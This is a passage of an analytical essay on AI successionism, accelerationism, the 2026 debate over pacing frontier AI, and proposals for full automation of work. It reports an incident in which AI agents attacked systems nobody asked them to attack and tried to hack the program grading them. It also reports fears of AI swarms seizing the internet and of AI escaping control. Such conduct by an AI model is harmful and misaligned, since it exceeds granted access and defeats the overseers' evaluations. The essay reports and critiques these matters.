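Sutton turns this prediction into a recommendation in the abstract of a lecture, *The future of AI*, where he calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says it should therefore be "embraced with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Patel that he feels pride because people are starting to design intelligence, and the minds they design will design others. For billions of years before this, the interesting things in the universe came about by copying, as when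 animals have young without understanding how a mind works. Sutton counts this shift to design as the fourth great stage of the universe, after the dust that formed stars, the stars that made planets and the planets that gave rise to life. He said it is "our choice" whether people see AI systems as their offspring or as strangers.

The link between intelligence and power is the weakest part of Sutton's prediction. Intelligence helped humans dominate other animals, but among humans the cleverest rarely rule, and the physicists who designed nuclear weapons did not decide how governments used them. Sutton could reply that the gap between people and superintelligence will be much wider than any gap between people, and that he means the long run. That may be right, but "over time" sets no date by which he could be shown to be wrong. His conclusion also covers augmented humans, so a transhumanist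 who hopes to merge with machines could accept every step of his argument without being a successionist.

Sutton draws political lessons from it too. *What is the future of AI alignment?* (Rifat, 2023) reports him as saying that it might one day be desirable, and even necessary, to grant autonomy to advanced AI agents. *AI fear exaggerated* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) reports that he said in Shanghai that year that AI and humans could both flourish through "decentralized cooperation", which he prefers to giving everyone a common purpose. His lecture abstract contrasts such cooperation with centralised control based on fear. Such cooperation protects people as long as they have something to offer or can refuse to deal, and superintelligence might remove both conditions.

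### Faggella and the worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, the founder of the AI research firm Emerj, thinks that most possible successors would be terrible and that people ought to aim for a good one. He defines a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it, and not humanity, determine the future of life. His argument begins with a comparison between species. Most people think that a human life contains more of value than a sea snail's, because a human can feel, understand and create so much more. Faggella sees no reason for the scale to stop at humans:

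1. Minds with richer experience and greater powers have greater moral value.
2. Artificial minds could exceed human minds by as much as humans exceed snails, or by more.
3. People should bring about the future that contains the most value.
4. Therefore people should build such minds and, once they are worthy, let them take over.

In June 2025 Faggella invited about a hundred people to a $30 million San Francisco mansion for a symposium on the worthy successor. Kylie Robison, who covered it for Wired, heard him say that a successor must be conscious and must have "autopoiesis", by which he meant an ability to keep evolving and to generate new kinds of experience by itself. Drawing on Spinoza and Nietzsche, he argued that most of the value in the universe is still undiscovered and that people should build something that can find it.

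The other speakers were less sure about building it soon. The writer Ginevra Davis warned that human preferences might be impossible to translate into AI, and suggested building systems that look for more universal values. The philosopher Michael Edward Johnson said that anyone who builds AI without understanding consciousness risks enslaving something that can suffer or trusting something that cannot. Faggella called the present race to AGI reckless and told Robison that his group was, if anything, advocating slower progress. On timing, he is closer to people who fear AI than to Page, who worried that fear would delay it.

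Faggella's argument has difficulty because it also ranks humans against each other. If greater powers of mind confer greater value, a brilliant adult would seem to matter more than a baby or a person with dementia, and few people who compare humans with snails are willing to say so. Faggella could count all minds above some threshold equally, but if that included all humans, a superior machine would have no stronger claim than they do. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a related problem in 1974 with the "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more enjoyment out of everything than people do that a rule of maximising enjoyment would sacrifice everyone to it. Most readers of Nozick take the example as evidence against the rule.

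Someone who accepts the ranking can still ask why the better minds need to replace the lesser ones when both could exist. Moravec's scheme left Earth to humans and gave the machines the rest of the solar system. The machines would lose little by this, since they don't need air. Faggella's argument gives people a reason to create great minds, but it gives them a reason to step aside only with further premises about scarce resources or humans getting in the way.

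### Musk and the biological bootloader

Musk argued against Page, but his phrase for humanity's role has since become a successionist slogan. Arena's *The Silicon Man* gives the early versions. On 3 August 2014 he tweeted: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was unfortunately more and more probable. On 2 April 2025 he repeated the idea without the hope or regret, saying that humanity "increasingly appears" to be such a bootloader. In an October 2026 post, he called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) judged that he had recast an old warning while keeping his concerns about safety.

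Musk's forecasts had also become blunter. In July 2026 he told The Economist that AI would exceed human intelligence within five years and that humans would no longer be in charge of the world within ten. The interviewer pressed him on how his companies would continue to exist in such a world, and Novak (2026) writes in *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* that his answers did not stand up to scrutiny.

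Two weeks after the October post, the biographer Walter Isaacson released a podcast interview with Musk, which Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) translated. Musk doubted that humans could stay in control of machines far more capable than themselves. He expected a superintelligence to treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule them. To make AI safe, he wants to build it to seek the truth and be curious about the universe, so that it finds human civilisation too interesting to destroy. He said nobody can stop the global race, so he would rather take part in it than watch. The chimpanzee comparison is less comforting than he seems to intend, because chimpanzees live in reserves as a result of people taking most of their forest, and people also put them in laboratories out of curiosity.

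Dean Ball and others read Musk's October post as welcoming humanity's replacement. Its wording supports that reading, because a computer no longer needs its bootloader once the main system is running. The case for a milder reading comes mainly from what Musk said afterwards. In the Tablet interview, as Huxiu translates it, he again suggested that humans might be only a bootloader, but he placed himself on "Team Human", hoped that superintelligent AI would protect people, and proposed storing copies of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. He also suggested giving AI the goal of maximising humanity's collective freedom of action.

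Together, these statements suggest that Musk expects humans to lose control, has come to accept it, and still wants people to survive, which falls short of wanting them replaced. His position has changed considerably since 2014, when he hoped this loss of control would not happen. By his present standard, human survival in a reserve would count as success.

### Objections and replies

If the successors have no inner life, replacing humanity with them would be a disaster even by most successionists' standards. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a technologically advanced civilisation with nobody there to enjoy it, "a Disneyland without children". Page's and Faggella's arguments would then fail, because they rest on the value of minds. Sutton's prediction could still come true, since machines without feelings could gather resources and power, but it is hard to see why humans should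 take pride in them.

Successionists can answer that consciousness probably comes with the right kind of information processing, whatever does the processing. Many philosophers hold some version of that view, but it does not imply that every intelligent machine would be conscious, and nobody has a reliable test. A language model trained on human writing will produce fluent descriptions of feelings whether or not it has any. Faggella's answer is better, because he makes consciousness a condition of worthiness and would wait until machines meet it. But until somebody finds a way to check, he has no grounds for handing over to any particular machine. Handing over too early could also leave no conscious being to correct the mistake.

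Consent is a separate problem, because people might refuse even a conscious, wise and happy successor. In a list of questions for Moravec, the essayist Gwern asked whether we have the right "to create a species that will inevitably dispose of us". One reply is that no generation has ever asked permission to have children, or consulted its elders about how the children would live. Sutton made another when he told Patel that most of humanity has no influence over nuclear weapons or even national governments. This is true, but people usually regard it as a defect in how the world is run, and it doesn't entitle an AI company to make that defect worse.

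Sutton evidently takes the objection seriously, because later in the same conversation he said it was very important that change be "voluntary rather than imposed on people." This fits badly with his claim that succession is inevitable, since people can refuse a change that is truly voluntary. He could reply that people will hand over power gradually, each for their own reasons, and that this is both voluntary and unstoppable. But people can each agree to a small step while nearly all of them object to the result, as when commuters each choose to drive and together cause a traffic jam. Faggella's definition has a similar gap, because it describes a successor that people would gladly prefer without specifying how many would have to agree or what would happen to those who didn't.

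The move from "inevitable" to "good" is the weakest part of Sutton's argument. Death is also inevitable, but few people conclude that they should welcome it early. Patel accepted all four of Sutton's steps and was still not reassured. He said that a future generation of Nazis would be human, yet we would be alarmed at handing power to them. Sutton replied that attitudes to AI depend on attitudes to change, and that he was open to change because he thought the present state of the world "pretty bad". Patel pointed out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that a Russian who was tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know which kind of change was coming.

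Sutton's best reply was narrower. He argued that nobody can control the distant future, and that people who insist it must go their way will end up fighting those who want something else. He thought they would do better to look after their own lives and families, and not feel entitled to rule because they were here first. This is sensible advice about the distant future, but it is less helpful for the next ten years, when engineers are choosing what to train AI systems to do and governments are deciding what to allow. Sutton grants that some forms of succession would be better than others, so even if he is right that it will come, people have reason to influence when and how. Patel suggested following the example of parents, who give their children sound values without planning their careers. When Sutton asked whether any values were universal, Patel said he thought not, but that parents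 manage to teach honesty anyway.

Page's insult implies that favouring one's own species is a prejudice like racism. The philosopher Bernard Williams disputed this in his 2006 essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined aliens who were wiser than people and had concluded that the world would be better without them. He thought a human who was persuaded by the aliens' arguments to side with them would have misunderstood the situation, and suggested that the right question to ask that person was "Which side are you on?" A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Alignment and Succession* similarly calls for "a certain territoriality", in which people are allowed, and even obliged, to protect themselves and resist attacks on their part of the universe, and may have goals without first justifying them to everybody else.

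Racists have said much the same about their own groups, so a defence of partiality needs limits. One useful limit is that people may protect their own but may not deny others what they are owed. A mother does no wrong by feeding her own child first, but she would by stealing another child's dinner. Declining to build a successor is more like feeding one's own child first, since a mind that doesn't exist cannot be deprived of anything. The charge of speciesism becomes more serious once conscious machines exist. Moravec's "disenfranchised bondage" would then need a much better defence than he gave it, even if the machines enjoyed their work.

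Another contributor to the same discussion replied that partiality could favour the machines. Someone might come to know an AI over many years, admire it, and choose it as a descendant in place of biological children. That person would be acting on ordinary affection rather than an abstract theory about the value of great minds. Anyone who expects to feel that way in fifty years, without having been tricked or made addicted, has some reason to take the feeling seriously now. But that condition is hard to meet when the AI's maker profits from the attachment. Succession would also decide who inherits everyone's property, including that of people who had not chosen an AI as their heir.

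## Accelerationists who would speed up technology and markets

Accelerationists approve of the process that produces the machines, whereas successionists approve of the machines themselves because they expect machine minds to be worth having. Accelerationists have never agreed on what that process will do to workers. Nick Land thought capitalism would use people up. Left-wing accelerationists wanted its technology to free people from their jobs, while Marc Andreessen expects it to give people more work at better pay.

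People who want the same thing to go faster can hope for opposite results, and this has been a difficulty for accelerationists since before the word existed. Land's 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* goes back to an 1848 speech in which Karl Marx supported free trade because he thought it would break up old nations, set workers against owners and so bring the revolution sooner. A merchant who wanted cheaper cotton would have supported it too.

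### Land and the runaway machine

In the spring of 1994 Land, then a philosophy lecturer at the University of Warwick, gave a talk called "Meltdown" at a conference on virtual futures. D'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* dates his best-known sentence to that year: "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Spike Art Magazine quotes another line, in which social order crumbles in "auto-sophisticating machine runaway".

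The idea behind Land's style is fairly simple and comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. A thermostat works by negative feedback. It turns the heating off when the room gets too warm, which keeps the temperature about the same. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and each pass through the amplifier makes the sound louder, until it howls. Land thinks capitalism is a positive feedback loop in which commerce and industry drive each other's growth. Sales pay for machines, the machines make goods cheaper, cheaper goods attract more buyers, and the extra profit pays for better machines.

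People take part in this loop as workers, customers and engineers, but on Land's account it doesn't exist for their sake. It grows in order to grow, and "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master." As machines take over more of what people do, the loop needs fewer people. In "Machinic Desire" (1993), Land had described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that must build itself out of its enemy's resources, which include human labour. He offers displaced workers no programme because he thinks nobody could carry one out.

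The philosopher Vincent Lê, in an essay that Mind Matters (2026) quoted, writes that Land finds this prospect joyous, and that people can contribute to it only by getting out of the way. Lê complains that later accelerationists share Land's excitement but not his conclusion, and hope instead that the upheaval will revive conservative human traditions. Land later wrote against democracy and helped found the neoreactionary movement.

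Land's theory has two weaknesses. The first is that positive feedback doesn't guarantee that a process will continue. Most such processes stop when they run out of something, as a fire does when it burns through its fuel or an epidemic does when it runs short of people to infect. The second is that compound growth, which is a kind of feedback, need not accelerate. Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year for about a century and a half, and the rate has hardly risen. Land could answer that AI will finally raise it.

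The second weakness is harder to repair. No event could count against Land's argument, because he defines capital as whatever keeps social and technological change accelerating. He dismisses left-wing accelerationism by saying that anything able to do this "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". If a socialist government automated its factories faster than any private company, he would have to call the government capital.

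### The left-wing demand for full automation

Land was dismissing Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, two left-wing political theorists who published their accelerationist manifesto in 2013. They shared his impatience with people who want to return to a slower, more local life, but they accused him of confusing speed with acceleration. Capitalism moves fast, they wrote, but always within the same limits, and it holds technology back through patent wars and a preference for small improvements to consumer gadgets. They also objected to the view that people are "mere drag" on a planetary intelligence. They wanted to choose the direction of technological development and then speed it up.

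Their book *Inventing the Future* (2015) turned this into four demands: full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and a weaker work ethic. By full automation they meant cutting necessary labour as far as possible, a looser goal than having machines do everything better or more cheaply than people. They accepted that people might want humans to keep doing some work, such as parts of caring for others.

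The demands support each other. Employers have little reason to buy a machine while people will do the job for less. If everyone received enough to live on without working, fewer people would clean offices at night for the minimum wage. Employers would have to raise wages or automate the work, and higher wages would make the machine the better investment. Automation would in turn produce the wealth that pays for the income. Srnicek and Williams therefore treated automation as something to fight for, not something they could leave to the market. The last demand, about the work ethic, matters because voters who think people should suffer for their pay are unlikely to approve the rest.

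Srnicek and Williams also insisted that a basic income be high enough to live on, go to everyone, and come on top of the welfare state. They thought a small payment that replaced other benefits would defeat the purpose, since people would still have to take whatever job was on offer and the state would in effect be subsidising low wages. The transhumanist James Hughes, by contrast, would have let a basic income replace several existing benefits.

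Srnicek and Williams's programme would weaken workers' bargaining power if it succeeded in automating most work. A basic income strengthens workers because they can refuse a bad job, but refusing hurts the employer only if the employer needs them. Once machines did nearly everything, a strike would not hurt the owners, and people would depend on their votes to keep the payments coming. Srnicek and Williams knew they needed political power, and they admired the patience of the free-market economists who spent decades after the Second World War building up think tanks and allies. That is a plan for winning a basic income, but it is less clear how it would help people defend the income once nobody needed their labour.

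In 2017, Nick Land argued that left-accelerationism rested on an artificial distinction between capitalism and technology, and had already collapsed back into ordinary socialism. He was right that the movement had faded under that name, but his reason was poor, because governments have repeatedly developed technology outside the market, including nuclear weapons and the early internet.

### The physics of e/acc

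Effective accelerationism came from people with different training. Verdon, the man behind the Beff Jezos account, is a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and later founded the chip company Extropic. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he and bayeslord adopt Land's idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Land called the process nihilistic, but they think it is good and try to derive that conclusion from physics.

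Jezos and bayeslord begin with the work of Jeremy England, a physicist who studies how matter organises itself when energy flows through it. Living things take in concentrated energy, such as sunlight or food, and give off heat. Jezos and bayeslord infer that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy and turn more of it into entropy (roughly, disorder). In their view, life spreads because copies of an organism use up energy faster than one organism does, and intelligence speeds this up because a creature that recognises patterns can find food without waiting for evolution. They also see companies and states as larger organisms, and believe a market moves resources to whichever of them is most useful to civilisation as a whole. They conclude that people should help this process along and keep regulators out of its way.

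*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on the website GreaterWrong, sums up the central claim as a principle of thermodynamics that favours ever more complex, intelligent and productive life. England's best-known result is more modest. In 2013 he derived a rule for any change in a system surrounded by a heat bath, such as a bacterium dividing in warm broth:

heat released ÷ temperature ≥ ln(chance of the change ÷ chance of its reversal) − entropy gained inside the system

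Here ln is the natural logarithm, and entropy is in units of Boltzmann's constant. Suppose a lasting change, one that is a thousand times more likely to happen than to reverse, leaves the system's internal entropy unchanged. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so the system must release at least 6.9 units of heat for each unit of temperature.

Jezos and bayeslord's argument depends on the converse, that changes which release more heat are more likely. This doesn't follow from the rule, just as a minimum price for houses doesn't mean that people prefer expensive ones. England has argued for something closer to their claim, but only for matter that an outside source keeps driving, and only under certain conditions. Thermodynamics also doesn't determine how fast changes happen, which leaves a gap in a philosophy about speed. At room temperature and pressure, for example, graphite is more stable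 than diamond, but diamond turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice.

Jezos and bayeslord draw their case against regulation from a theorem of the statistician Ronald Fisher, which says that natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate proportional to the variation in fitness. If half of a population leaves one offspring each and the other half leaves three, the average is two. Three quarters of the next generation then come from the more fertile half, so if offspring take after their parents, the average rises to 2.5. If everybody had left two offspring, the average would have stayed at two. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that rules slow down improvement when they make companies behave alike.

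This argument gives some support to letting companies experiment. But "fitness" in Fisher's theorem just means leaving more descendants, and the theorem also applies to bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics. Markets favour good behaviour only where customers, courts or laws make bad behaviour unprofitable. If the most profitable AI company were the one that skipped its safety tests, competition would push other companies to skip theirs too.

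### From what the universe does to what people should do

Even if the physics were right, people would still need a reason to go along with it. Jezos and bayeslord want to follow the "will of the universe". A reader of the post answered with a story about a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines, saying the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor then explains the nitrogen cycle in detail. The science might be accurate, but it would give nobody a reason to let her die.

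David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that writers often move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. The founding post does this by changing one word. Near the beginning, it says that matter captures free energy and converts it to entropy. By the time it mentions the will of the universe, it says that civilisations convert free energy to "utility". Entropy is a physical quantity, and a forest fire produces it much faster than a forest does. Utility means usefulness or well-being, which requires someone to benefit. The post has added a value judgement that does not follow from the physics.

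Some defenders reply that it is pointless to fight the universe, because you will lose. But if faster growth is inevitable, nobody needs to campaign for it, and if people can delay it, they have a choice and need reasons for whichever option they take. A better defence would leave out thermodynamics and argue that growth has lifted billions of people out of poverty, that conscious life is valuable, and that a richer and larger civilisation could support more of it. Many people who have never heard of e/acc believe all that. But anyone who defends growth because it benefits people has to object when it starts to harm them, a condition that defenders avoid when they appeal to the universe instead.

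The movement's founders are vague about whether biological humans should remain. They write that consciousness will have to move into non-biological materials to reach the stars, and that parts of e/acc, including Jezos, consider themselves "post-humanists". They add that we would never have existed if every ancestral species had been afraid of new branches, which is true, but most of those species are extinct. They don't say in the post that they want people to die out, or offer a plan for keeping them.

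Critics have accused Jezos of not caring whether the successors are conscious. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong post, calls this entirely false. It finds the real disagreement in his claim that nobody need worry about intelligent "zombies" with no inner life, because he expects conscious minds to outcompete them. He may be right, but the founding post gives no evidence that consciousness makes a system better at gathering energy. Companies stopped doing their sums by hand and adopted spreadsheets, even though human bookkeepers are conscious and spreadsheets presumably are not.

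The founding post doesn't mention jobs or wages. It does say that resources typically go to organisations that are useful to civilisation, and it gives no separate rule for individuals. If the same rule applied to people, someone whose work no machine owner wanted would have no claim on anything. The post does not draw this conclusion, and some followers would surely reject it, but the argument from energy gives them no grounds for doing so.

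### Andreessen's promise of more work

Andreessen fills this gap with an optimistic theory of employment. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 names Land, Jezos and bayeslord among the movement's patron saints and borrows Land's term "techno-capital machine" for the combination of technology and markets. But Andreessen says the machine is not anti-human and serves people, whereas Land thought people were serving it.

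He relies on a standard account of how technology raises wages. A worker with a better tool produces more, so employers can afford to pay more, and competition for workers makes them do it. Prices fall too, and customers spend what they save on other things, which other people have to make. He argues that human wants have no limit, so there is no fixed amount of work for machines to use up. In a June 2023 essay, he wrote that people had feared mass unemployment from outsourcing in the 2000s and from robots in the 2010s, yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever.

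That March, in "Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment", he had given a different reason for calm. Prices of televisions, software and toys had been falling for years, while those of health care, education and housing had soared. He blamed regulation, which he said kept new technology out of those industries. If the trend continued, the regulated industries would take up a growing share of the economy. He imagined a family buying a wall-sized television for $100 and a four-year degree for $1 million, with 99.99 per cent of the money going to the degree. AI, he argued, can't eliminate jobs in industries where it isn't allowed.

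This second argument reassures workers, but it depends on governments blocking the technology, which Andreessen wants them to stop doing. If he got his way in hospitals and schools, he would have to fall back on the standard account. That account has a good record, but past machines could each do only some of what people do, so workers who lost one task could move to another that machines still did badly. Even if machines did everything better, people might keep some work through comparative advantage, by specialising in the tasks where they are least far behind, but that work would not necessarily pay enough to live on.

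Andreessen also rejects a universal basic income, which left-wing accelerationists want people to have if the jobs run out. He writes in the manifesto that it would "turn people into zoo animals to be farmed by the state". He thinks people are meant to be useful, productive and proud. Srnicek and Williams regard that belief as the work ethic they hope to weaken. Both sides want machines to take over as many tasks as possible, but Andreessen offers no plan for a collapse in wages, which he is confident won't happen.

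### The argument over slowing down in September 2026

For three years e/acc's opponents were mostly researchers and campaigners outside the top management of the leading AI companies. Then, on 12 September 2026, the head of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that, since about that summer, AI had been helping to build the next generation of AI, so each advance was contributing to the next. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially cause hundreds of billions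 of dollars in damage.

Amodei wanted companies to keep improving their models, but more slowly, so that safety work could keep pace. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not have used the time to learn much from the weak models of that period, just as they could not learn human psychology from bacteria.

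Other companies agreed quickly. Altman promised the same kind of evaluators in a reply reproduced in Reece (2026), *Pacing the frontier*. Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave more cautious support. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, mentions an earlier letter, from July, in which 1,134 of their employees asked the government to build the means to pace development.

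President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said guardrails were possible, but complained that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. On 14 September, he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*).

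Trump wants to beat China in a race, and would presumably be happy for it to go slowly. His argument doesn't require a theory of energy or capital, but it is the most serious practical objection to pacing, since a country that slows down alone may lose its lead. Amodei accepts this point but says a coordinated approach could preserve the American lead, and he also supports restricting exports to China. They disagree about whether rivals can verify that each other has slowed down, which Amodei thinks is difficult but worth attempting.

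In their own writings, the accelerationists mostly lean towards Trump's side. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening governments into rules that would hurt smaller competitors. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) found that Trump and his allies dismissed the September proposal in similar terms, as overblown or self-serving. The suspicion doesn't show that the danger is invented, but it is reasonable, because an agreement among the leading companies to slow down could also protect them from competition, and Amodei had asked for a waiver from antitrust law.

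Verdon's reading of Fisher in his founding post implies that such an agreement would make the whole industry slower to adapt, because companies that accept common limits become more alike. Andreessen put the moral objection more strongly in 2023, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is a form of murder. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, also takes this objection seriously.

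A rough calculation shows where the two of them disagree. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths. Delaying it by a year would then lose 60 million lives, or 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. If the extra year lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points, it would save more lives on average than it lost, even leaving out future generations. The principle that delay loses lives is therefore not enough to decide the question without an estimate of the risk. Andreessen thinks the risk is close to zero, so in his view delay would only lose lives.

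Enthusiasts for AGI evidently disagree about how fast to develop it. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Venkatesh Rao (2026) defends pacing in the name of acceleration, adapting a soldiers' saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". An accelerationist could agree because a serious accident might bring far harsher restrictions than anything Amodei proposed, as happened to nuclear power in several countries. Ben Goertzel (2026), an AGI researcher and former chronicler of the Extropians, called the proposal dubious in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* and suggested in the title that it was never going to succeed. He also thinks the prediction that superintelligence would kill everyone is extremely wrong.

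By the end of the month the White House had accepted part of the proposal. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) bluntly summarized its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation, including speed limits, to keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement. He still thought that pausing AI altogether was neither feasible nor desirable.

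In 2017 Land predicted that acceleration would leave people less and less time to make decisions, and that when they finally announced that something must be done, accelerationists would laugh and ask, "You're finally saying that now?" Some later events fit this prediction. The feedback Amodei described, with AI building better AI, is the closest thing yet to Land's loop, and rivalry with China gave Trump a reason not to slow down. But the people asking for a slowdown ran the companies at the centre of the process, and they secured outside evaluators within weeks, which does not fit Land's view of humans as its helpless hosts. Land's theory cannot settle in advance whether they will also win a binding limit on speed, which depends on law and diplomacy.

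For workers, the dispute was mainly about timing. Amodei lists serious economic disruption among the dangers of AI, and a slower pace would give people more time to retrain and governments more time to prepare. But he expects progress to "still seem fast", and his plan does not limit how much human work AI may eventually do.

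## Founders who expect or want all work to be automated

Slowing AI down would give workers more time, but the leading laboratories would still be trying to build machines that can do most paid work. OpenAI committed itself to this goal in its April 2018 charter, as The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported. In the charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and commits to trying to build it, though it would also consider its mission fulfilled if it helped others do so.

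OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also describes AGI more vaguely, as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". The charter's definition is easier to test, because anyone could compare machines with paid workers, job by job. But it falls short of full automation. Machines could meet it by outperforming people at 60 per cent of paid work, leaving people the rest, and an employer might still prefer a person if the machine cost more. The definition sets out what machines should be able to do without specifying how many people should still have jobs afterwards.

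The laboratories are starting by automating their own work. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI was aiming for an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Built for Broad Benefit* (2026), OpenAI predicted that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within the next few years. It also said that safety researchers need AI systems that can test ideas and find mistakes, because making AI do what people intend is a hard research problem.

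In the same statement, OpenAI predicts that people will become more important as AI improves, because they will decide what is worth doing. That may be true, but making those decisions may not provide many jobs. A shipping line, for example, needs far fewer people to decide where its ships go than it once needed to sail them.

Amodei of Anthropic makes a similar prediction about research but treats its full automation as a danger. In January 2026 he estimated that AI models might be only one or two years from building their successors on their own. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that AI could hardly program at all four years earlier and now did most of the programming at the big AI companies. He wants independent testers to check whether powerful models can automate research, because that could bring other dangers sooner, such as biological weapons and AI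 that escapes control.

Altman has since moved closer to this position. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that Altman called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" on a podcast released on 6 December. But he wanted limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself, and was not very confident that companies could let the process run without anything going wrong for people.

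### Mechanize and life without wages

The founders of Mechanize go further than either laboratory, since they both predict full automation and want it. *Life after work*, by Barnett and colleagues, begins by predicting that wages will collapse. They attribute this to economic theory without explaining it, but the usual reasoning is that once a machine can do a job as well as a person, an employer has no reason to pay the person more than the machine costs. If a program can do an accountant's work for 50 cents an hour, the accountant can earn about 50 cents an hour, which is too little to live on. Economists disagree about whether wages must fall that far.

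They argue that the same machines will multiply output. A human workforce takes decades to grow, but companies could add digital workers and robots as fast as they could build the hardware, until there were trillions. Barnett and colleagues say most people could not lose their jobs without a massive rise in output. That claim is too strong, because output multiplies only if the machines are much cheaper than people or far more numerous. If a machine does a $30-an-hour job for $29, the worker loses $30 an hour and the employer saves one dollar. Machines good enough to do every job would probably be much cheaper or more numerous, but workers could go through years of less productive automation first.

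With output so high, people could live on assets and government payments. Most families in rich countries already own some property or have a retirement fund, and Barnett and colleagues expect even small holdings to pay for a comfortable retirement. A family with $20,000 in shares, however, would need them to rise fiftyfold before a 4 per cent return paid $40,000 a year. Barnett and colleagues expect the welfare state to support people who own almost nothing. They point out that governments in developed countries spent less than a tenth of national output on social programmes in the early twentieth century and now spend between 15 and 35 per cent. They concede that people without capital might live drearily "and perhaps even starve", but consider the risk small, at least for citizens of rich democracies, who are a minority of the world's population.

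Barnett and colleagues compare full automation to the end of child labour. Children as young as five used to help on farms because their families could not afford to keep them idle. As machines made families richer, parents stopped sending their children to work, and governments built schools and outlawed most child labour. Barnett and colleagues suggest that future lawmakers may come to see adult work as unnecessary too, or even inhumane. The history shows that a society can do without a kind of work it once thought essential. But the children who stopped working had parents who still earned wages and shared them out of love. If every adult in a family loses their wages, the family has to rely on its investments and on benefits that depend on the support of strangers who vote.

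Their other comparison is with Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce. Only citizens can claim most welfare benefits, which include pensions of at least $5,700 a month and retirement as early as 50. Moravec made a similar comparison with Kuwait and its neighbours in 1993. In the automated version, all humans are in the position of the citizens, and each has thousands of robots. But Qatar's citizens are rich mainly because the state sells natural gas and shares the proceeds among a few hundred thousand people. Many countries with cheap labour remain poor. The comparison would fit better if governments owned something as valuable as the gas, such as a large part of the AI industry, but Barnett and colleagues do not propose this. It also raises the question of who counts as a citizen. A garment worker in Bangladesh who lost her job to machines owned in California would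 have no claim on the US Treasury.

### Checking the $150,000

Barnett and colleagues also offer a calculation. They consider a tenfold rise in output a very conservative estimate. If US tax revenue rose in proportion, they write, the government could fix Social Security's finances, lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. They don't show their working, but round figures for 2025 give a similar answer:

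| | 2025 | After a tenfold rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| US output | $30 trillion | $300 trillion |
| Federal revenue | $5 trillion | $50 trillion |
| Federal spending other than Social Security | $5.5 trillion | $5.5 trillion (assumed not to grow) |
| Left for payments to adults | nothing | $44.5 trillion |
| Payment to each of 270 million adults | nothing | about $165,000 |

The result depends heavily on the assumption that other spending stays the same. That spending could grow by about 70 per cent before the payment fell below $150,000. If spending on health care, defence and everything else grew as fast as the economy, no money would be left for the payment.

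Congress would also have to tax profits, land and investment income much more heavily. About five sixths of federal revenue comes from income and payroll taxes, which people pay mostly out of their wages, and Barnett and colleagues expect wages to collapse. Paying every adult $150,000 would take 13.5 per cent of the new output, while federal revenue already takes about 17 per cent of today's, so finding the money would be mainly a political problem.

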